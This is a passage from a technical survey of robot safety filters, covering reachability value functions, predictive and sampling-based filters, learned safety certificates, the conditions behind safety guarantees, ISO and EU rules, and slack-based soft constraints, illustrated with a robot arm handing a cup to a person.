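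The formula changes if there are disturbances, such as the person stepping forward at up to $w$ metres per second. The hand must then brake to a standstill and retreat as fast as the person advances. The worst margin becomes $p - (v+w)^2/(2a)$, provided the arm has room to retreat. If the hand is moving at 1 m/s and the person may advance at up to 0.2 m/s, the smallest safe gap rises from 0.25 m to 0.36 m.

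Where no formula exists, a computer stores the values of $V$ at the points of a grid and updates them until they converge. Wabersich and colleagues did this for their pendulum, whose state has two dimensions, angle and angular speed. They used a grid of 101 × 201 points, and the computation took about a minute on a laptop. To allow for numerical error, they counted a state as safe only if its value was at least 0.02.

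The computation and memory required rise steeply with the number of dimensions. The race car's state has five dimensions: two for position, and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. Wang and colleagues used a grid of about 159 million points, even though it had only 13 speeds and 17 turning rates. With 100 points per dimension, a six-dimensional state needs $100^6 = 10^{12}$ points, and storing one four-byte number at each takes four terabytes. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of points by 64 and requires shorter time steps. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, so its 14-dimensional state needs $10^{28}$ points at 100 per dimension.

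Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six dimensions in 2023, and Wang and colleagues gave the same figure in November 2026. Engineers can sometimes work around this limit by splitting a robot into smaller subsystems or using a simplified model, but both take additional design effort.

### Checking for a way out during operation

A filter can work without a full description of the safe set if it checks in each cycle that the robot will still have a safe way out after the proposed command. The monitors in the previous section that simulate the command followed by braking use this method, which engineers call model predictive shielding. In the general form of the method, the simulated fallback must reach the terminal set, a small set of states already known to be safe, within a fixed number of cycles called the horizon. For most robots, the terminal set can be the collision-free positions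 at rest.

A predictive safety filter searches for the way out instead of relying on one fixed policy. In each cycle, it looks for a plan of $N$ commands that solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_0 - u_{\text{nom}}\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i \notin \mathcal{F},\quad x_N \in \Omega_{\text{end}},$$

where $x_0$ is the present state and $\Omega_{\text{end}}$ the terminal set. The filter sends only the first command, $u_0$, and plans afresh in the next cycle. The robot doesn't have to carry out the rest of the plan, as long as some such plan always exists.

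That a plan will always exist is not obvious, since a new search could come up empty. Control engineers call the property that it never does recursive feasibility, and prove it by induction. Suppose that the filter has a valid plan $u_0, u_1, \dots, u_{N-1}$ and sends $u_0$. The robot arrives at $x_1$, as predicted. From there, the remaining commands $u_1, \dots, u_{N-1}$ still lead safely to $x_N$, which lies in the terminal set. The plan is now one command short. But the terminal set is controlled-invariant, so some command $\bar u$ keeps the robot inside it, and

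$$u_1,\ u_2,\ \dots,\ u_{N-1},\ \bar u$$

is a valid plan of full length. The filter may find a plan that suits the nominal controller better, but it always has this one. The same argument works in every later cycle, so one valid plan at the start is enough.

For the arm at 1 m/s, a plan might be one cycle at constant speed followed by fifty cycles of full braking. One cycle later, the fifty braking cycles remain, and the filter adds one cycle of standing still to complete the plan.

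The argument assumes that the robot actually reaches $x_1$. To allow for bounded disturbances, robust versions predict the set of states the robot might reach and require all of them to avoid failure and end in the terminal set. This set of reachable states grows with the length of the prediction, which makes the filter more cautious.

The horizon and the fallback determine how much freedom the filter leaves the robot. A plan with room for only 0.3 seconds of braking must start at 0.6 m/s or less to end at rest, so the filter would hold the arm to that speed even if the nearest person were ten metres away. On the pendulum, Wabersich and colleagues found that the safe set grew as they lengthened the plan from 2 to 5 to 20 steps. At 20 steps it was slightly larger than the set computed on the grid, which the allowance for numerical error had made a little smaller. A weak fallback also shrinks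 the set. If the arm's fallback brakes at only 1 m/s², the arm needs 0.5 m to stop from 1 m/s, twice the distance it would need if it braked as hard as the motors allow.

A fallback can't always bring the robot to rest. The car in Wang and colleagues' example has a minimum speed of 0.1 m/s, so its fallback slows to about that speed while steering away from the edge of the track. Wang and colleagues use this fallback in a backup control barrier function, which simulates it for five seconds and applies the barrier condition to the whole simulated path. The filter can then correct commands gradually instead of switching to the fallback.

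*Safe Input Regulation for Robotic Systems* (Singletary, 2022) develops two filters of this kind, one of them for microcontrollers with very little computing power. The tests included a simulated industrial arm and real racing drones. In one of the drone applications, described by Wabersich and colleagues, a filter kept a pilot's drone inside a virtual fence at around 100 km/h, using only the onboard sensors and computer.

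### Sampling commands and sampling disturbances

A solver that optimises one plan step by step in every cycle may settle on a bad plan when obstacles leave several separate ways out. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) draws many plans at random instead. The filter predicts the state after the nominal command and simulates hundreds of command sequences from that state. If at least one sequence stays clear of the failure set and ends in the terminal set, the filter passes the nominal command and stores the best sequence as a backup. If all fail, it sends the next command of the stored backup and extends the backup by one command, as in the proof above.

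Safety therefore doesn't depend on the number of samples. Too few samples only make the filter miss ways out and intervene unnecessarily. Park and colleagues limit this with a bound on restrictiveness. If the number of samples satisfies

$$N \geq \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + 1\Big),$$

then, with probability at least $1-\beta$, the filter intervenes only when the chance of drawing a safe sequence is at most $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 10^{-16}$, this gives 757 samples. It is easy to see why so few are enough. If more than a tenth of all sequences were safe, the chance that 757 independent draws would all miss them is below $0.9^{757}$, or about $10^{-35}$.

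The bound is weaker than it sounds because it depends on how the filter draws its samples. A narrow gap between two obstacles may be a good way out that random sequences almost never find, and the filter can then intervene unnecessarily without violating the bound. Park and colleagues acknowledge this, and much of their design aims to improve the samples. They use twelve clusters of sequences that repel one another, so that some pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right. In a simulation with one robot among obstacles, the robot reached its goal with this filter but got stuck with a rival filter that sampled around a single sequence. Across a grid of starting positions, the new filter intervened at 4,672 and the rival at 5,730. Drawing ten times as many samples reduced the new filter's count only to 4,549, so choosing better samples helped far more than drawing more of them.

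Park and colleagues also simulated a road junction without traffic lights, where a neural network controlled all the cars. They ran 100 test cases each with three, four and five cars. The network alone caused collisions in 4, 12 and 15 cases respectively, and with the filter there were none. The filter intervened in 8, 21 and 38 cases, so with five cars it intervened in at least 23 cases that would have ended without a collision anyway. The state of five cars has 15 dimensions, far too many for a grid-based method. However, the model was deterministic, and the filter was not tested on physical vehicles.

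Knoedler, So and colleagues (2025) sample the disturbances instead of the commands. Their method, the robust policy control barrier function of *Safety on the Fly*, drops the maximum over commands from the recursion by fixing one policy and computing the worst margin the robot meets under that policy. The best policy does at least as well, so this margin never exceeds $V$. An earlier theorem shows that this margin is a valid barrier function for any choice of policy. In each cycle, the filter simulates the policy under random disturbance sequences and passes the smallest margin and its gradient to the barrier quadratic program.

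For the braking arm, the stopping distance grows with speed at the rate $v/a$. A simulation that records the gap every tenth of a second misses the exact moment when the hand stops. This hardly affects the smallest gap but causes large errors in the gradient. Knoedler and colleagues fit a smooth curve through the recorded gaps and take the minimum of the curve, which eliminates the error for a vehicle that brakes at a constant rate.

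The robust filter was tested on a small quadcopter, with an obstacle placed where the planned flight path was densest. It simulated 64 disturbance sequences over five seconds, ran 100 times a second on a laptop, and treated the difference between the simple model and the real quadcopter as a disturbance. On six random flight paths, the quadcopter never hit the obstacle. A version that assumed a perfect model, with the same $\alpha$, collided every time. That version could avoid collisions with a small enough $\alpha$, but the right value would have to be found by trial. The robust filter was safe at every value tested.

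The filter was tested on only six flight paths, and the theory leaves two gaps. The filter covers only the 64 disturbance sequences it samples, not every disturbance in the allowed range. It also has no terminal set, so the simulation ends after five seconds without checking that the robot can stay safe afterward. In a simulation of a Segway, a five-second horizon made the safe set too large and the filter failed, whereas ten seconds was enough and thirty made no visible difference. A short horizon makes the robot too cautious if the filter has a terminal set, and unsafe if it doesn't. Suppose the arm is 0.2 m from the person, moving toward them at 1 m/s, and the simulation covers only 0.2 seconds. Under full braking, the arm travels 0.16 m in that time, so the simulation ends with 4 cm to spare and the filter accepts a state from which a collision is certain.

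### Training a network to estimate the value

A neural network can replace the grid. It takes the state as input and returns an estimate $V_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Nobody has to label states as safe or unsafe for it, because the recursion supplies the target. Training picks states at random and adjusts the weights to reduce the average of

$$\Big( V_\theta(x) - \min\big\{ g(x),\ \max_u \min_d V_\theta(f(x,u,d)) \big\} \Big)^2.$$

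Because the target contains the network's own output, a wrong value function can satisfy the equation. For example, if training covers only states in which the gap is at least −0.1 m, a network that returns −0.1 for every state satisfies the equation exactly but marks every state as unsafe. Wabersich and colleagues mention two ways to rule out such false solutions. One is to discount the future slightly, as *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) does for a robot hand that turns objects in its grip. The other is to use a finite horizon, where the value at the end is known to equal $g$.

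Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) take the second approach in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*. They train one network for the last stretch of time, freeze it, and use it as the fixed end point for the stretch before. To find the best command, they try the upper and lower limit of each motor in turn and compare the network's values for the resulting states. Testing only the limits is reasonable because the safest command usually lies at one of them. They find the worst disturbance the same way. Towards the end of each stretch, they compare the network with simulated runs and penalise it more heavily for rating an unsafe state as safe than for the reverse. They report accurate value functions on test problems with up to 80 dimensions, and a filter trained this way kept a physical model car from colliding.

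Other researchers train a network directly as a barrier function, penalising it wherever a sampled state violates the barrier condition. Knoedler and colleagues warn that this penalty alone can produce a very small or empty safe set, because the network can avoid most violations by classifying almost no states as safe.

Low training error does not prove that a learned set is safe. A proof requires that the inequality

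$$V_\theta(x) \leq \min\big\{ g(x),\ \max_u \min_d V_\theta(f(x,u,d)) \big\}$$

holds at every state where $V_\theta(x) \geq 0$. The robot is then outside the failure set now, because $g(x) \geq 0$, and some command leads to a state where $V_\theta$ is again non-negative. Repeating the argument covers all later cycles. The network doesn't have to match the true value for this, and it may underestimate as much as it likes. But training only makes the error small on average, at the states it sampled, and in both directions. Suppose the arm is moving at 1 m/s with a gap of 0.24 m. The true value is −0.01 m. If the network returns +0.01 m, its error is just 2 cm, but the filter accepts a state from which the hand will hit the person at 0.2 m/s or more.

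Jang and Xiao (2026) also point out in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* that the errors have no preferred sign, so unsafe states can be labelled safe without warning. Their training makes the claimed safe set as large as possible while searching for states that violate the inequality, so that the set grows towards the true one from the inside.

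*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) builds part of the guarantee into the network. The worst future margin can never exceed the present one, so the value equals the present margin minus a correction that is zero or positive. The network learns only this correction, which for the arm is the stopping distance $v^2/(2a)$. A state that is already in collision with a known obstacle therefore never counts as safe, however badly the network estimates the correction. But if the network underestimates the stopping distance, the filter brakes too late. In simulations and on real ground and aerial robots, the method avoided collisions better than filters based on geometry or hand-designed functions.

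Closing the remaining gap requires verifying the trained network. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) calls for formal verification, in which software proves the inequality for whole regions of states instead of testing single points. The number of regions tends to grow quickly with the number of dimensions, so verification brings back part of the computation that the network avoided.

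Statistical checks take less computation. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) uses conformal prediction, a method that derives error bounds from test data, to show that a learned filter is safe with high probability. For example, if 3,000 simulated runs from random starting states all stay safe, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.1% of such runs would fail. This bound applies only to starting states drawn the same way as in the test, and it doesn't identify the states in which the filter fails.

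### Choosing a method

| Method | Size of the safe set | Computation | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value function on a grid | The maximal set, apart from numerical error | Up to about six dimensions in advance, then very little in each cycle | Covers every state on the grid and every disturbance in the allowed range |
| Run-time check with a terminal set | Smaller if the horizon is short or the fallback weak | A simulation or an optimisation in every cycle | Holds from the first valid plan onwards, if the predictions are correct |
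| Learned value function | Close to the maximal set if training succeeds, but possibly too large | Long training in advance, then little in each cycle | None until somebody verifies the network |

A filter with a larger safe set usually interferes less with the controller. On the pendulum, the filters with the largest sets changed the controller's commands least, although the differences were modest.

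Wang and colleagues recommend the grid for robots with few dimensions and known equations of motion. For more complex robots they recommend learning, specifically reinforcement learning if only a simulator is available. They compare ways to build a certificate in advance, so they leave out most run-time checks. But a run-time check is often the better choice for a robot that works near people and can stop quickly, because a poor fallback slows the robot without making it unsafe.

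The same property provides a way to use neural networks safely. Hsu and colleagues describe filters in which a network supplies the fallback policy and a simulation checks in every cycle that this fallback still leads to the terminal set, so the network itself doesn't have to be proven safe. A seven-joint arm could learn to swing sideways as well as brake, which would let it work closer to people than braking alone. If the simulation shows that a swing started after the next command would end in a collision, the filter rejects that command and starts the swing while it still works.

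## What a safety guarantee covers

A safety proof has the form "if these conditions hold, the robot never fails", and most of the work of applying one lies in the conditions. A typical theorem for a filter that protects a safe set $\Omega$ goes as follows. Suppose that

1. the robot starts in the safe set: $x_0 \in \Omega$;
2. the model error stays within its bound: $d_k \in \mathcal{D}$ at every step;
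3. a permitted command always exists: for every $x \in \Omega$, the motors can deliver some $u$ with $f(x,u,d) \in \Omega$ for all $d \in \mathcal{D}$;
4. the filter knows the state $x_k$ when it chooses the command;
5. the command takes effect at once, and the robot cannot fail between two updates.

Then $x_k \notin \mathcal{F}$ for every $k$, whatever the nominal controller proposes.

This follows from controlled invariance, because in every cycle a permitted command keeps the robot in $\Omega$.

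In *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, Kim (2026) complains that researchers often assume that a permitted command exists when they ought to prove it. They then prove only that a robot is safe if some controller keeps it safe. Kim gives the deliberately absurd example of an object right at a wall, moving into it at the speed of light, that can brake at only 1 m/s². Anyone who assumes that a safe controller exists for this object can "prove" that it never hits the wall.

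### The start and the model

The starting condition is the easiest to meet, because an operator can switch the filter on while the robot stands still in free space. The condition fails if someone switches the filter on while the robot is moving, or if a person suddenly steps into the arm's path. No filter can prevent contact if the arm is moving at 1 m/s and the person is 0.2 m away.

If the protected line is some distance in front of the person, though, the barrier condition makes the speed-commanded hand back away after crossing it. With $\alpha = 2$ per second, a 5 cm violation shrinks to 7 mm within a second.

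Model error is harder to rule out. Suppose the designer allowed for worn motors that brake at 1.6 m/s², so the filter requires a gap of 0.31 m at 1 m/s. If a heavy load reduces the actual deceleration to 1.2 m/s², the hand hits the person at about 0.5 m/s, even though the filter worked as designed.

The designer can widen the bound, which makes the robot more cautious everywhere. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, instead make the guarantee weaken gradually as the error grows. They add a margin to the barrier condition:

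$$\dot h \geq -\alpha h + \gamma_1 \lVert b\rVert + \gamma_2 \lVert b\rVert^2.$$

As before, $b$ measures how strongly each part of the command raises $\dot h$. The term with $\gamma_1$ keeps the robot in the original set as long as the delivered command differs from the intended one by at most $\gamma_1$. When the error is larger, the robot may leave the original set, but the term with $\gamma_2$ keeps it within a slightly larger one whose size the theorem gives.

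For the arm with speed commands, $\lVert b\rVert = 1$, so the margin is a constant, say 0.05 m/s. With $\alpha = 2$ per second, the speed limit becomes $v \leq 2(p - 0.2) - 0.05$. If the hand moves up to 0.05 m/s faster than commanded, it does not cross the line. If it moves 0.09 m/s faster, it can end up at most 2 cm past the line. With perfect motors, it stops 2.5 cm short. On this arm, the designer could get the same effect by moving the line back 2.5 cm. The method is more useful on robots where $b$ changes from state to state.

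Designing such a filter does not require an estimate of the error, but calculating how far the guarantee extends does. Every valid barrier function would allow the extra margin if the motors had no limits. Because real motors are limited, the margin uses up some of the available braking, and there may be no permitted command left.

### Braking that the motors cannot deliver

Kim calls a function a *candidate* barrier function until someone shows that real motors can satisfy the barrier condition at every state in the claimed safe set. Distance to an obstacle is always a candidate, but whether it is valid depends on the robot.

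In simulations with ten round obstacles, Kim first tested a point-like robot and a three-joint arm that both take speed commands. Every method, including a naive rule that only checks whether the next position is free, avoided collisions in all 100 trials per setting. Kim then gave the point-like robot inertia, with accelerations of up to 5 m/s² as commands. The naive rule led to collisions in 87% to 93% of trials. A filter that applied the barrier condition twice prevented all collisions when both constants were 1 or 2 per second. With both constants at 5 per second and a top speed of 3 m/s, the robot collided in 82% of trials. The solver ran out of permitted commands in only 2% of trials, so a filter that keeps returning commands isn't necessarily safe.

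These results make some published demonstrations less convincing. If nothing around it moves, a robot that stops the moment it receives a zero command can always stay safe by stopping, so a clean safety record is weak evidence that its filter works. The speed-commanded version of the arm also benefits from this simplification.

For the arm with acceleration commands, the missing check is whether the arm can always brake as hard as the filter requires. If both constants equal $\alpha$ and $h = p - 0.2$, the filter requires $u \leq \alpha^2 h - 2\alpha v$, and the proof covers states with $v \leq \alpha h$. At a given speed, the filter is strictest at the smallest permitted $h$, which is $v/\alpha$. There the condition becomes $u \leq -\alpha v$. An arm that can brake at 2 m/s² can always comply if $\alpha v \leq 2$. With $\alpha = 4$ per second, the designer must therefore also limit the hand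 to 0.5 m/s.

*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides such checks for any robot whose equations of motion are linear. The checks certify that the filter will keep finding permitted commands throughout a region, and they identify conflicts that no choice of constants can remove.

Conflicts become more likely as the number of constraints grows. One person in front of the arm limits only how fast it may advance, but a second person behind it also limits how fast it may retreat. Kim also simulated a robot among 20 moving obstacles, controlled by a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The robot collided in 19.4% of 500 episodes without a filter and in 10.8% with one. Kim names conflicting constraints and the time between updates as two likely reasons for the remaining collisions.

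### Sensors, delays and updates

If the sensor overestimates the gap by 2 cm, the filter can let the speed-commanded hand come within 18 cm of the person instead of 20. Errors in measured speed can have a larger effect. If the hand moves at 1.1 m/s but the sensor measures 1 m/s, the arm needs 0.30 m to stop and the filter allows only 0.25 m.

The margin of Nanayakkara and colleagues also helps here, because a wrong state leads to a wrong command. With $\alpha = 2$ per second, a 2 cm error shifts the speed limit by 0.04 m/s, which is less than the margin of 0.05 m/s. Alternatively, the filter can accept a command only if it is safe for every state in a set that is sure to contain the true one. Hsu and colleagues apply this idea to a mobile robot in an unmapped building. The robot's filter accepts a command only if the robot could still stop within the space that its sensors have already shown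 to be free. People hidden behind a corner are harder to handle, because they can walk out. Hsu and colleagues describe one method that checks whether the robot will detect anybody hidden there before a collision becomes unavoidable.

Delay lengthens the stopping distance because the hand keeps moving at full speed until it starts to brake. At 1 m/s, a delay of 100 ms adds 0.1 m to the 0.25 m of braking. A filter that ignores the delay commands braking when the hand is 0.25 m from the person. The hand then starts to brake with 0.15 m left and hits the person at 0.63 m/s.

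A fixed allowance of 0.1 m is enough only if the hand keeps a constant speed during the delay. If commands already on their way to the motors accelerate the hand at 2 m/s², it covers 0.11 m during the delay, reaches 1.2 m/s and needs another 0.36 m to stop, for a total of 0.47 m. Because the filter sent those commands, it can predict the hand's state when the next command takes effect and run its test from that state. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) uses such a prediction in a simulated cruise control, where the filter tolerated a 50% error in the estimated delay. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) addresses delays that the designer's model leaves out.

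Infrequent updates cause a related problem. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that guarantees proved for continuous time do not automatically extend to filters that sample the state at intervals. A robot hand moving at 10 m/s travels 10 cm in a 0.01-second control cycle. If a filter checks only the predicted position at each update, it can approve a swing that passes through a person's forearm, because the positions on either side are both collision-free. The designer can enlarge the forbidden zone by the distance the hand can travel in one cycle. For barrier filters, Hsu and colleagues note that engineers usually enforce the condition with some margin, because the proof does not cover changes in $h$ between updates.

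Each of these allowances requires extra distance. If the hand has room to back away and no earlier command makes it accelerate, the distances for the arm at 1 m/s add up as follows.

| Allowance added | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|
| None: braking at 2 m/s², a motionless person, no delay, exact sensors | 0.25 m |
| The motors may brake at only 1.6 m/s² | 0.31 m |
| The person may lean in at 0.2 m/s | 0.45 m |
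| Commands may take effect 100 ms late | 0.57 m |
| The sensor may overstate the gap by 2 cm | 0.59 m |

### Worst case or high probability

The 0.59 m is a worst-case figure. It protects the person for every combination of braking, leaning, delay and sensor error within the stated ranges, however unlikely. A probabilistic guarantee asks for less:

$$P\big(x_k \notin \mathcal{F} \text{ for all } k \geq 0\big) \geq 1 - \delta.$$

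Suppose that in 99.9% of handovers the person leans in at no more than 0.1 m/s. With the other allowances unchanged, a gap of 0.51 m then covers those cases. But up to one handover in a thousand may end in contact even though every assumption was correct. (It also matters whether $\delta$ applies to one handover or to the robot's whole working life.)

Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner, which may occasionally bump into something, but not where a failure can kill. Many dangerous events in road traffic are rare because they are extreme, so a statistical assessment can miss them.

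Worst-case guarantees have the opposite weakness. If the designer allows for a person who might walk towards the arm at a brisk 1.6 m/s, even a motionless robot hand with perfect brakes needs 0.64 m of clearance to back away in time, so it can never deliver the cup. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Some filters use the person's behaviour so far to narrow the range of motion they allow for. Hsu and colleagues point out that this usually removes the guarantee for all future time unless the designer makes further assumptions about the person.

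The distinction is also less clear when the bounds come from data. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists methods that learn a robot's dynamics from measurements and give an uncertainty range with each prediction. A controller can treat that range as a worst-case bound. But if the range holds with 99% probability, a proof that relies on it can guarantee safety with at most 99% probability. Schoellig and colleagues warn that one such method, Bayesian linear regression, gives ranges that are too narrow if the designer has assumed the wrong form for the model.

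### The charge of absolute safety

Hsu and colleagues argue that a safety guarantee only states conditions under which a specified kind of failure will not occur. They are answering the common objection that rigorous guarantees aim for "absolute safety" and so set a standard that no machine can meet. Engineers of self-driving cars call the conditions the operational design domain, which may restrict a car to certain roads, weather and times of day.

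The arm's operational design domain is the ranges in the table and the speed of 1 m/s. Within this domain, the hand does not reach the person. The guarantee does not apply if somebody lunges forward, and it does not cover whether the robot drops the cup.

This answers the objection that the standard is impossible, but someone must still show that the conditions hold. *Physical AI* recommends monitors that check during operation whether the sensor data are fresh, how uncertain the state estimate is, whether the robot moves as the model predicts and whether the motors can carry out the correction. If a check fails, the robot needs a fallback. Such monitors have limits, and the survey cautions that small tracking errors do not prove a model correct. For example, observing an arm brake gently all day provides little evidence of how well its worn motors brake at full strength.

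### What a certificate assesses

Product certification deals with another risk, that a part meant to protect people doesn't work when they need it. ISO 13849, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, grades safety functions, such as an emergency stop, from performance level a to level e. The grade reflects how rarely the parts of the control system that carry out the function fail dangerously. At level d, the average probability of a dangerous failure must be below one in a million per hour, and at level e below one in ten million. Assessors also consider whether the design has redundant channels and how well it detects its own faults.

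A thousand arms that each run 2,000 hours a year accumulate two million hours. At level d, the expected number of dangerous failures across the fleet is below two a year for each safety function. A dangerous failure injures someone only if a person is in danger before anyone discovers the fault. The level does not show whether the function is adequate for its purpose. A stop that reliably triggers at 0.25 m can reach level d even if the arm needs 0.35 m.

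ISO 10218 applies to industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the finished installation, including its tools, workpieces and surroundings. The 2025 revision is more explicit than the 2011 edition about how reliable safety functions must be. It also adds cybersecurity requirements where tampering could endanger people, and incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people, including limits on contact force.

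According to Mantis Robotics' announcement, *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026), its commercial robot arm meets Part 1 of both standards and has 47 safety functions, all at performance level d. SGS Fimko, a Finnish testing company, issued the certificate. The announcement does not list the 47 functions, but it describes a system that detects moving objects within the arm's range and adjusts the arm's speed. Mantis says this lets the arm work without a fence at up to 10 m/s.

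A level d rating for such a system covers how reliably it detects and slows. It does not cover the controller that decides where the arm goes, which can be as unpredictable as any other nominal controller. The announcement also makes the marketing claims that the arm is the first of its kind and has 47 functions, compared with 17 in common rivals, but the number of functions does not measure safety.

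Chips and operating systems can also be assessed. NVIDIA says its robot computer, IGX Thor, contains a "safety island", a separate processor with its own power supply and clock. The company calls it capable of safety integrity level 3, the second highest of four levels in IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is building IGX Thor into its system for detecting people.

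### Robots that fall when the power goes off

For an ordinary industrial arm, the last resort is to cut the power. Brakes then clamp the joints and hold the arm in place, so this fallback policy works even if the computer fails. A robot that balances on two legs can't rely on the same fallback. In the newspaper Mint's article *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore says that a humanoid without power "can fall over and crush you". Some models weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg).

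In the theorem's terms, standing still is a safe state for the clamped arm even under a zero command. The humanoid can stay upright only while its sensors, computer and motors work, so its fallback depends on the parts whose failure might trigger it. Neura Robotics says its 80 kg humanoid first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself to reduce the risk to people nearby.

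The planned standard ISO 25785-1 covers robots that need active control to stay balanced, including four-legged and wheeled balancing machines as well as humanoids. It applies only to workplaces that keep the public out. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea in February 2026 that the project was approved in May 2025 and that publication was planned for around May 2028. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a parallel project to adopt the text as a European standard.

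### The law in the European Union

The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. There is no transitional phase, according to *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* from DGUV, the German accident insurers. The regulation sets general health and safety requirements, and European standards supply most of the technical detail, as EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU* explains.

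Some high-risk products need an assessment by an outside body. *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG, lists among them safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The firm reads the rule as covering any machine learning in a safety function, which would include a neural network that decides when the arm must brake. The term "self-evolving" leaves room for dispute, though, because such a network often stops changing after training.

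A law in force since 27 July 2026 exempts machinery from the technical requirements that the EU's AI Act places on high-risk systems. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). An opinion article in Social Europe, *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, objects that until then no binding AI-specific rules protect workers from, say, an emergency brake that fails to recognise a person. According to EUROGIP, the general safety requirements still apply, and manufacturers may meanwhile use standards written for the AI Act. Those standards are voluntary, so the objection still applies to manufacturers who do not follow them.

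### Proved but not certified, certified but not proved

If a filter runs on an ordinary laptop and the operating system pauses it for 200 ms, an arm moving at 1 m/s travels 20 cm before the next command arrives, and even a flawless proof no longer applies. A separate safety processor reduces that risk, but most research on humanoid safety doesn't cover such matters. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, while fewer dealt with standards.

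Conversely, assessors can certify a stop function that has no barrier function. A light curtain, a row of beams across the entrance to a robot cell, can cut the motor power when somebody breaks a beam, and assessors can rate it at level d or e. The installer uses the stopping time and the speed at which people approach to calculate how far from the robot to mount it. The curtain stops the arm equally abruptly whether the person is an intruder or a colleague coming to collect the cup.

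## Soft constraints, penalties and priorities

The safety theorem in the previous section assumes that a permitted command always exists. A designer can often guarantee this for one constraint, but two constraints that are each easy to meet alone may leave the robot no command that meets both.

Suppose the robot's hand is between a seated person's face and the palm of their outstretched hand. The person leans forward and draws the palm back, so the face and palm both approach the robot's hand at 0.3 m/s. Each is 0.25 m away, and the filter enforces a clearance of 0.2 m from each with $\alpha = 2$ per second. That leaves 0.05 m to spare on each side, so the barrier condition lets each gap shrink at no more than 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 m/s. The robot must therefore move away from the face at 0.2 m/s or faster to satisfy the face constraint, and towards the face at 0.2 m/s or faster to satisfy the palm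 constraint.

A solver that receives both inequalities reports that the problem is infeasible and returns no command. Morton, Arrizabalaga and colleagues (2026) warn in *ElastiQP* that the robot then has nothing to execute, possibly at a dangerous moment. A complex robot can have hundreds of constraints, so brief conflicts are likely, especially after an unexpected disturbance. In *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, Kushwaha and Biron (2025) list infeasibility as an open problem for hard barrier filters on robots that learn.

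If a robot can always stay safe by stopping, its hard constraints never conflict. *Nested Field-of-View Barriers for Teleoperated Multi-Robot Relay Chains* (2026) describes such a case, in which a zero command satisfies every barrier. Conflicts arise when something moves on its own, or when the motors are too weak to satisfy the constraints. *Geometric Acceleration Obstacles* (2026) allows for obstacle constraints that conflict with each other or with motor limits, and softens them when the hard problem has no solution.

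### Slack and its price

To soften a barrier condition, the designer adds a slack variable $\delta$:

$$\dot h \geq -\alpha h - \delta, \qquad \delta \geq 0.$$

A large enough $\delta$ satisfies this inequality whatever the robot does, so the constraint can no longer make the problem infeasible. A penalty on $\delta$ in the objective discourages unnecessary slack.

Physical limits should stay hard, because a command that exceeds them is useless. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026), slack appears only in the barrier conditions, so it cannot widen the range of allowed commands. Morton and colleagues likewise keep the equations of motion hard, since relaxing them could produce torques that don't match the accelerations in the same solution.

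Slack also provides a way to express a preference. Suppose the arm is 0.5 m from a single motionless person, where the barrier condition permits up to 0.6 m/s. The nominal controller proposes 0.5 m/s, but the person would like the hand to approach at no more than 0.1 m/s. The filter solves

$$\min_{v,\,\delta}\ (v - 0.5)^2 + \text{penalty}(\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \leq 0.1 + \delta, \quad \delta \geq 0.$$

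The slack variable ensures that only speeds above the cap are penalised. *PlaCo* (2025), which describes a software framework for robot control, explains that a direct penalty on the distance from a limit would apply on both sides of it. With a cap of 0.1 m/s, such a penalty would also apply to a speed of 0.05 m/s.

A common choice is a squared penalty, $w\delta^2$. Above the cap, the smallest sufficient slack is $v - 0.1$, so the filter minimises $(v-0.5)^2 + w(v-0.1)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

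$$v = \frac{0.5 + 0.1w}{1 + w}.$$

The hand moves at 0.3 m/s with $w = 1$ and at about 0.136 m/s with $w = 10$. Its speed stays above the 0.1 m/s cap for every finite $w$, even though the arm could slow down to the cap.

With a linear penalty, $\lambda\delta$, the derivative is $2(v - 0.5) + \lambda$, so $v = 0.5 - \lambda/2$ until the speed reaches the cap of 0.1 m/s at $\lambda = 0.8$. For any larger $\lambda$, the speed stays at exactly 0.1 m/s.

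| Weight | Speed with a squared penalty | Speed with a linear penalty |
|---|---|---|
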